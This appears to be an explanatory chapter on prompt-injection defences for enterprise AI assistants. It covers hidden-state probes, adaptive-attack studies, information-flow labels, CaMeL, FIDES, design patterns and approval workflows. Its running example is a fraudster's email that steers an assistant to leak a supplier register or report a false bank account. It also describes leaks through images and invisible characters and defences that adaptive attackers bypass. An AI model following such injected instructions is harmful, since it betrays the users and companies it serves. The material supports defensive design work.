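A model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, for every token it reads. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that these numbers differ when the latest tool result contains an injection, even in models that go on to follow the injection.

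The researchers ran eight open-weight models, with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, on AgentDojo tasks. Just before each model began its reply, they recorded a hidden state, h. They then trained a probe, a very simple detector that gives each position in h a weight, w, and adds up the results:

p = σ(w · h + b)

The constant b shifts the score, and σ turns it into an estimated probability, p, that the latest tool result contains an injection. Training used eight combinations of setting, attack and developer instructions. The hardest test used 16 combinations in which all three were new.

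On that test, the best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979. An AUROC of 0.95 means that the probe rates a randomly chosen reply after an injection higher than a randomly chosen reply after clean text 95% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. These results are slightly inflated because the researchers used the hardest test to pick which layer of each model to report.

Detecting an injection doesn't stop the model from following it, so when p exceeded 0.5, Dong's team had the software insert a short passage at the start of the model's reasoning, telling it to watch for injected instructions. The software kept doing this for the next three turns. The team compared this method with adding a safety reminder to every tool result. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then the share of clean tasks completed.

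| Model | No defence | Reminder in every tool result | Passage inserted when the probe fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2%, 65.6% | 18.2%, 68.0% | 2.9%, 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2%, 93.8% | 7.6%, 90.7% | 3.0%, 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6%, 92.4% | 0.1%, 89.0% | 0.0%, 89.7% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0%, 70.6% | 15.0%, 66.3% | 7.0%, 66.8% |

The probe helped most on Qwen3-8B. On Qwen3.5-27B, the reminder did almost as well as the probe and takes a developer minutes to add. Inserting the passage at every turn, without a probe, also stopped most attacks but reduced usefulness more, with Qwen3-8B completing only 54.3% of clean tasks.

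Using the method directly requires access to a model's hidden states, which most business customers of commercial assistants don't have. A company could perhaps get around this by running a small open model beside a commercial assistant as a detector. When Qwen3-8B was given other models' transcripts, its probe detected injections about as well as those models' own probes.

It would first need to measure false alarms on its own records, because roughly a quarter of the examples in the hardest test contained an injection, whereas almost none of Maya's search results would. For Qwen3-8B, the probe's signal most closely matched the idea that a tool result contains "a directive about how I should respond", so a document full of legitimate instructions might produce a similar signal.

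### Attackers who prepare for the defence

Most of these results come from attacks prepared without studying the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face. The defences included spotlighting, StruQ, Meta's version of SecAlign and several text classifiers.

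Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Human attackers in a competition also got past every defence they faced. The attackers had many tries and could learn from each failure, so these figures don't mean that nine in ten injected emails would work against a company. But a low success rate for fixed attacks is poor evidence of how a defence will hold up against a determined attacker.

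Later researchers have responded by making their tests adaptive. Dong and colleagues had a language model keep rewriting injections until they compromised the agent, and the probes still detected them with AUROC scores of 0.999 and 0.992 on the two models tested. These results are encouraging, but the search selected injections for compromising the agent, not for evading the probe. The test that targeted the probe only added a sentence asking the model not to represent the injection internally. An attacker who could see the probe's score and revise the text to lower it would be a harder test.

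Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their competition with new scenarios and models, because any fixed set of attacks goes out of date. They conclude that training alone isn't enough and call for designs that keep untrusted text from controlling what an agent does. One such design, CaMeL, has also been tested on AgentDojo.

Developers have also published results from tests against adaptive attackers. Anthropic reported a 1% attack success rate in one such test, which PYMNTS describes as still a meaningful risk.

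### Many attempts at a small chance

If each attempt has the same probability of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The formula subtracts the chance that every attempt fails from 1. At a 1% success rate, each attempt has a 99% chance of failing. The chance of 100 failures in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

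| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |

Reducing the attack success rate from 1% to 0.2% is valuable because an attacker then needs 347 independent attempts, rather than 69, for an even chance of at least one success. Sending 347 emails is easy, but it is more likely to attract attention than sending 69.

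Real injection attempts often aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in Gray Swan's tests, the attack success rate against that model was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the rate would be about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The rate for Opus 5 was also lower than independence would predict, at 2.0% after 15 attempts instead of about 3%.

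The likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a test has 100 scenarios. Ninety always resist, and each of the other ten falls to one attempt in ten, so the average success rate is 1% per attempt. After 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded in all ten weak scenarios and none of the others, for a success rate of 10%. If every scenario had the same 1% chance of falling per attempt, the rate would be about 63%. Maya's company can't tell from the average whether its assistant is in a strong scenario or a weak one.

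If an attacker sends the same email to 100 employees whose assistants use the same model, and the employees ask similar questions, the email may work on nearly all of the assistants or on none, so the 100 emails aren't independent attempts.

An attacker who sees why one email failed can improve the next, so a success rate measured on first attempts may understate the later risk. Software can make this harder by hiding why it blocked a message and by alerting an administrator after the first few blocked injections from one sender. But the attacker may not need to practise on the company's own system, as Bargury's team showed by using a separate instance of Copilot.

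## System designs that limit a misled model

Microsoft advises developers to assume that indirect prompt injection will happen and to design systems that limit the harm. For Maya's company, that means assuming the fraudster's email has already misled the model and working out what the surrounding software can still prevent. That software can block a tool call, but it has much less control over what the model writes to Maya.

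### Labels for origin and readers

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, and code checks the label before the data goes anywhere. The theory dates from the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to AI agents. Each label records where the data came from and who may read it, and data that an outsider could have written is labeled untrusted.

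When the software combines two pieces of data, x and y, it works out the new label like this:

origin(x, y) = trusted if both x and y are trusted, and untrusted otherwise

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The symbol ∩ means the people who are on both lists. A result is therefore no more trusted than its least trusted input, and only people allowed to read every input may read it. A model can draw on any part of its context, so the software gives the model's output the combined label of everything the model has read.

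Suppose Maya's assistant can send email as well as search, and the fraudster's message tells it to send him the supplier register. As the model reads the question and the four search results, the label on its context changes:

| Text the model reads | Label on that text | Label on the whole context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's question | Trusted; anyone | Trusted; anyone |
| Supplier register | Trusted; finance team | Trusted; finance team |
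| Dev's contract message | Trusted; finance team and Dev | Trusted; finance team |
| Pellwick's invoice email | Untrusted; Maya and Pellwick | Untrusted; Maya |
| Fraudster's email | Untrusted; Maya and the fraudster | Untrusted; Maya |

The model then writes a call to send the register to the fraudster. The call and its contents carry the last label in the table, and the software applies two tests before running it:

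1. An action with consequences may go ahead only if the call and all its inputs are trusted.
2. Data may go to a set of recipients only if all of them are on its list of readers.

The call fails the first test because its origin is untrusted, and the second because Maya is the only permitted reader. Either failure would stop the email without the software having to recognise the injection. The second test alone wouldn't be enough, because an injection could still make the assistant delete Maya's calendar entries, which sends no data to anyone. With only the first test, Maya could still deliberately share a confidential record, as long as no outsider's text had influenced the call.

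The context would be labeled untrusted even without the fraudster's email, because Pellwick's genuine invoice is also untrusted. If Maya asked the assistant to email the account number to the finance director, the software would block that email too. Checking labels on an ordinary assistant is therefore safe but often useless, so researchers have looked for ways to keep outside text away from the model that chooses the actions.

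The labels can also be wrong. Eve's false sales report was an internal file, so a simple rule would have marked it as trusted, and an executive's hijacked mailbox would cause the same problem. If Maya pastes a supplier's paragraph into her own document, the software has to keep the paragraph's original label, or the paragraph becomes trusted. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might upgrade a document to trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it, but they warn against relying too heavily on such detectors. Once a document is upgraded this way, the guarantee depends on the classifier having been right.

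### CaMeL writes the plan before reading the email

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, in 2025. It builds on Willison's "dual LLM" proposal of 2023, in which one model plans and has tools but never reads untrusted text, while a second, quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor to CaMeL, describes how the original works:

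1. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from a record, the quarantined model extracts it.
4. The interpreter stores the fact with a tag used to track where the data may flow.
5. Before each tool call, policies written as Python functions check the tags and can refuse the call.

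If Maya asked for Pellwick's account number to go to the finance director, the program might look like this:

```
records = search_enterprise("Pellwick bank details")
account = ask_reader("What is Pellwick's account number?", records)
send_email("finance director", account)
```

The fraudster's email can't add a fourth line or change the recipient, because the planning model finished the program before the software fetched any email. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that, in general, an injection cannot add a call to an agent's plan when the plan is fixed in this way, but it can make an answer wrong. In this program, the quarantined model could return 7716, and the director would receive it.

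The tags protect against a different attack. In an example from the same work, an agent without tags has a plan that sends a reply, and an injection makes the quarantined model copy private notes into the reply. The plan runs as written and leaks the notes. With tags, the software can detect that the reply contains data the recipient may not read.

Tags can still miss information that leaks through the program's choices. Suppose a program sends Pellwick a message only if the quarantined model answers "yes" to a question. An injection could make the model answer "yes" only when a private record mentions a rival supplier, so Pellwick could tell whether the record mentions one by whether the message arrives. Each such choice reveals only one bit, but a program that loops could make many choices, and ZombieAgent also leaked its data a little at a time.

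The planning model can also undo the separation. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports new tests of CaMeL that included the request "read a file and follow its instructions precisely", which a fixed plan can't safely fulfill. With the policies turned off, the planning model wrote a loop that converted each instruction in the file into a tool call. This gave the attacker control of the actions, and two injections succeeded.

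### FIDES hides untrusted text as it goes along

FIDES, the design by Costa and colleagues, chooses one tool call at a time, so each choice can use earlier results. When a search result arrives, the software compares each field's label with the label on the planning model's context. If adding a field would make the context less trusted, the software stores that field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still use the name in a later tool call, and the software substitutes the contents just before checking the labels.

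Suppose Maya asks the assistant to warn the finance director if any email gives an account for Pellwick that differs from the one in the register. The planning model receives the register's entry, because it is trusted, but receives only names such as `email_1` and `email_2` in place of the two emails' bodies. It has a quarantined model check whether each email mentions a different account, and limits the answer to yes or no. It then uses the answers to decide whether to send the warning.

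The fraudster can make the quarantined model output "no", so the director gets no warning. He can't use that answer to tell the assistant to send him the register, because a yes-or-no value can't contain an instruction. FIDES includes each value's type in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no but reject an untrusted paragraph. The planning model can also request the full text of a hidden email, but its context then becomes untrusted and the software blocks any further consequential actions.

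| | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Who plans | A model that writes a whole program from the request | A model that chooses one call at a time |
| Who reads untrusted text | A quarantined model without tools | A quarantined model without tools, or the planning model if it gives up its trusted context |
| What the software tracks | A tag on each value in the program | Origin and readers for messages, calls and values |
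| What the software blocks | Calls that fail a policy | Calls that fail a policy |

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) treats CaMeL and FIDES as forms of the dual LLM pattern because both keep untrusted data out of the planning model's context. Like CaMeL, FIDES can still leak information through the assistant's choices. Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can prevent forbidden direct flows of data, but explain that an attacker who sees the order of the tool calls may still infer something. Preventing this would mean blocking almost every visible action after the assistant had read a secret, which they consider too restrictive.

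### Security, completed tasks and cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using an attack that assumes the attacker knows the agent's tools. The table lists the number of real injections that succeeded, then the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
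| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The label checks stopped the attacks in both designs, so FIDES's advantage is that it usually completes more tasks. It did worse in the travel tasks because the policies allowed many travel tools to run after the agent had read untrusted text, while GPT-4o sometimes mishandled the hidden variables.

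A better model recovered some of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES with its checks on completed 64.5% of the office tasks, compared with 70.0% for an unprotected o1 agent. The gap was much wider in banking, where the figures were 56.2% and 96.2%. Averaged equally over the four settings, the protected agent completed about 61% of tasks and the unprotected one about 84%. Costa and colleagues report a smaller loss of 6.3% in their summary, but they measured it with FIDES's checks turned off.

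In 95% of the office tasks, the planning model could choose its calls without seeing any untrusted text, but 44% of the banking tasks depended on the content of that text. This is encouraging for enterprise search because Maya's usual request, to find something and tell her about it, resembles the office tasks.

The zeros in the table come with two caveats. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, but the researchers excluded them after reviewing each case. Across the agents they tested, one reason for excluding an attack was that it changed only the wording of an answer. The researchers also labelled as untrusted every field that an AgentDojo attack uses, so the labels were right by construction, whereas a company that labels its own records will make mistakes.

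Accounts of CaMeL agree that it improves security but differ on how much usefulness it loses. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss in AgentDojo tests as comparatively modest and the security as substantially better than with spotlighting. In the reruns in *The LLMbda Calculus*, every attack failed with policies on, but the share of completed tasks fell sharply. With policies off, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. Much of the protection in that category therefore came from the policies, which someone has to write. Stricter policies may explain part of the disagreement about lost usefulness.

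*ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also significantly slower than prompt-based or filtering defences, because its planning model writes long programs, sometimes has to rewrite them after an error, and needs extra calls to the quarantined model. FIDES also makes extra model calls, and Costa and colleagues had not yet tried to make it efficient.

Research in 2026 has mostly tried to extend these designs to more situations. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* covers systems in which several agents work together. If one agent includes an injected sentence in a message to another, the second agent's planning model may treat it as a request, much as ServiceNow's agents passed on the instructions in a support ticket. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal way to state rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before running it. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that the Randori system achieved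 near-perfect security with no loss of usefulness. That result would remove the main objection to these designs if other researchers can replicate it.

### Simpler patterns

A company can get some of the same protection by building an assistant that does less. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this. They share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. The examples below apply the patterns to Maya's assistant.

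| Pattern | What the assistant does | What the fraudster's email can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | Picks from a fixed list of actions, such as showing a supplier's register entry, and never sees the result | Nothing, because the model doesn't read it |
| Plan-then-execute | Lists its tool calls before reading any records | Change the contents of those calls |
| Map-reduce | Has a separate model read each record and return only an account number, then compares the results in code | Falsify the result for that one email |
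| Dual LLM | Plans with one model and reads with another | Falsify what the reading model returns |
| Code-then-execute | Writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Falsify values in the program |
| Context-minimisation | Deletes the user's wording from the context once it has served its purpose | Almost anything, since this pattern guards against text in the user's own request |

The map-reduce pattern counters the override in the Copilot demonstration because an instruction to disregard all other records has no effect on a model that can see only one. For Maya's question, one model would return 2093 from the register, another 2093 from the invoice, and a third 7716 from the fraudster's email. Code would then show her all three answers with their sources, making the conflict obvious.

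This design takes one model call per record and works best when the answer has a simple form. If Maya asks why last month's cartons were late, the explanation may depend on reading a delivery note and a complaint together. Letting the separate models return whole sentences would help, but those sentences can carry an injection into the final step.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also considered an assistant for email and calendars. They judged that a fixed plan would rarely make it less useful, because its actions shouldn't depend on outside messages anyway. But they warned that when a user replies to an attacker's email, a hidden instruction could make the assistant put private data in the reply, encoded in characters that don't appear on the screen. The plan wouldn't prevent this leak, because it allows the assistant to send that email to that recipient.

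### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a quick test that doesn't require labels. An agent may do no more than two of these things in one session without supervision:

- A: process untrustworthy inputs
- B: access sensitive systems or private data
- C: change state or communicate externally

The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third item, C, also covers actions that don't send data out, such as deleting a file. Maya's assistant does A and B whenever a search returns a supplier's email. To follow the rule, it would need a person's approval, or another reliable check, before doing C.

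Meta allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. For example, it could research packaging prices on the web, permanently lose the ability to communicate outside, and then open the company's records. The order matters because an injection from the web may still be in the context, so the agent must be unable to send anything out by the time it opens the records.

The rule is easy to apply, but its categories are broad. Meta suggests letting an assistant send email only to trusted recipients. Pellwick might be a trusted recipient, but Maya still wouldn't want it to receive a rival's prices. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't cover misinformation in the agent's response. An assistant that can only search and answer satisfies the rule, but it could still tell Maya to pay the account ending 7716.

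### Fewer permissions and a narrower search

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. MITRE recommends it in ATLAS for agents that act for one user, for agents with special privileges, and for tools that several agents share. An agent acting for Maya should never have a permission that she lacks. A shared tool should take on the limits of whichever agent calls it, which prevents the confused deputy problem.

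OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it is authorised to take. Maya's account can open five years of supplier contracts, but her question about one bank account requires none of them. For payment questions, the software could search only the supplier register, the payment policy and recent mail from addresses already on file. This would exclude mail from the fraudster's new address, but it would also exclude a genuine message from Pellwick's new contact, and Maya would have to widen the search herself to find it.

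Making the assistant read-only by default takes even less effort. It can search and write drafts, but someone has to enable sending, deleting and paying separately. The assistant does less as a result, though this may matter little to a company that bought it to answer questions. Read-only access doesn't prevent a leak through an image or a link in the answer, so the controls on displaying output still matter.

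MITRE's most specific recommendation is to restrict tool calls once untrusted data has entered the context, either by blocking automatic calls or by asking the user to confirm them. Maya's assistant would be tiresome to use if this applied to every tool, because almost every search about a supplier returns outside email. MITRE lets the strictness depend on the consequences of the call, so the assistant could run a second search freely but wait for her approval before sending an email.

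### When people approve without looking

User confirmation works well when the user would check the action anyway. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it. This takes little extra effort, and the user sees the exact text before it goes out.

Approval is less reliable when requests are frequent. Suppose Maya approves 30 actions a day and one action in 5,000 is malicious. On average, she would work for about eight months before seeing a malicious one, and by then she would expect approving to be safe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may let unsafe actions through. They also expect checking to be much harder on a voice assistant than on a desktop screen.

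The approval request can mislead Maya if the model writes its summary, because the injection that caused the action can also influence the description. A summary such as "Send Pellwick the information it requested" sounds harmless but omits the attached price list. Ordinary code should therefore generate the summary from the actual tool call. Maya still wouldn't see data hidden in non-printing characters, so the software should remove those first.

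Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that requiring approval only for messages sent outside the company would prevent data from leaving, but an injection could still use Maya's real account to ask a colleague to approve a payment.

MITRE suggests requiring more approval for riskier actions, with little oversight for minor tasks and possibly several approvers from different organisations for serious ones. It also says a separate auditing agent might help if a person makes the final decision. An auditing agent that reads the fraudster's email could be misled by the same injection, so it should look mainly at the proposed action.

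### Logs

Logging does not directly prevent attacks, though MITRE notes that it may discourage attackers who want to stay hidden. MITRE recommends recording the agent's inputs, outputs, tool use, identity and intermediate steps, as well as the data it accessed. Keeping the labels in the log too would make it more useful after an attack. Once someone at the company had recognised the fraudster's email, an administrator could list every answer that drew on it and contact the employees who had read those answers. Without labels, the administrator would know only which searches had returned the email.

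### Microsoft's layers

In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) divides its defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail.

| Layer | Examples | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent the injection | Careful developer instructions, spotlighting | Probabilistic |
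| Detect it | Prompt Shields, with alerts to the company's security team | Probabilistic |
| Limit its effects | Permissions, sensitivity labels that keep files away from Copilot, blocked image and link leaks | Deterministic |
| Ask the user | Approval before an email goes out | Depends on the user |

Microsoft says it doesn't rely on blocking every injection, and that when researchers report a leak, it fixes that leak and looks for variants. It gives blocked image leaks as an example. A year later, SearchLeak got data out of Copilot through an image request, so the block evidently covered fewer routes than Microsoft's description suggests. A deterministic block is certain to work only on the cases its rule covers, and someone has to anticipate those cases.

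The same account lists FIDES under research for a future generation of defences, separately from the measures Microsoft was already using. Microsoft's researchers had shown how to track labels through every answer, but that doesn't mean that Copilot did so in 2025.

### A false answer on Maya's screen

Every design so far controls what the assistant does, but in the bank-details attack the assistant does nothing forbidden. Maya reads the wrong account number in its answer and sends the money herself.

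In their tests of FIDES, Costa and colleagues by default treat a reply to the user as having no consequences, so the software checks labels only before tool calls. One AgentDojo attack makes the assistant recommend that a traveller visit a particular place. FIDES doesn't prevent it, because the attack neither changes the plan nor sends out private data. The software could refuse to use untrusted text in answers, but the researchers expect that to make the assistant much less useful. For example, it could no longer tell Maya what Pellwick's invoice says.

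CaMeL has the same limit. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL's developers examined the two injections that succeeded against it in their tests. In one, the user had asked the assistant to make a payment by following a document's instructions, which the developers considered outside the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop. In the other, the assistant quoted hotel reviews word for word, which AgentDojo counted as a successful attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* found similar cases in four separate systems and concludes that they mark a limit of information-flow control itself. That seems right, since labels record where a sentence came from, not whether it is true.

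Labels could do more if the assistant made the payment itself. Under the strict form of the first test, the software would reject 7716 because that number came from an outside email, and accept 2093 because it came from the register. An assistant with permission to pay could then be safer against this particular attack than one that only answers questions, where the number loses its label when Maya retypes it. The rule has to cover the payment's inputs as well as the decision to pay. In the FIDES tests, the policy for sending money checked only whether the planning model had chosen the call in a trusted context, so it could have allowed a payment to a fraudster's account if the number was passed in a hidden variable.

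Costa and colleagues suggest showing the origin label to the user. They did not test whether people would act on it, and how the software attaches the label probably matters a lot. If one quarantined model reads all of Maya's search results together, its whole answer is labeled untrusted, including a number it copied from the register. Maya would see the same warning on nearly every answer about a supplier and would soon stop noticing it.

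Maya would learn more if each value had a label. If a separate model reads each record, the software can put "supplier register" beside 2093 and "outside email, first message from this address" beside 7716. Maya then has a reason to call, and she sees no warning when the only number comes from the register. Even with correct labels, she wouldn't know about a record that the search left out, such as the payment policy.
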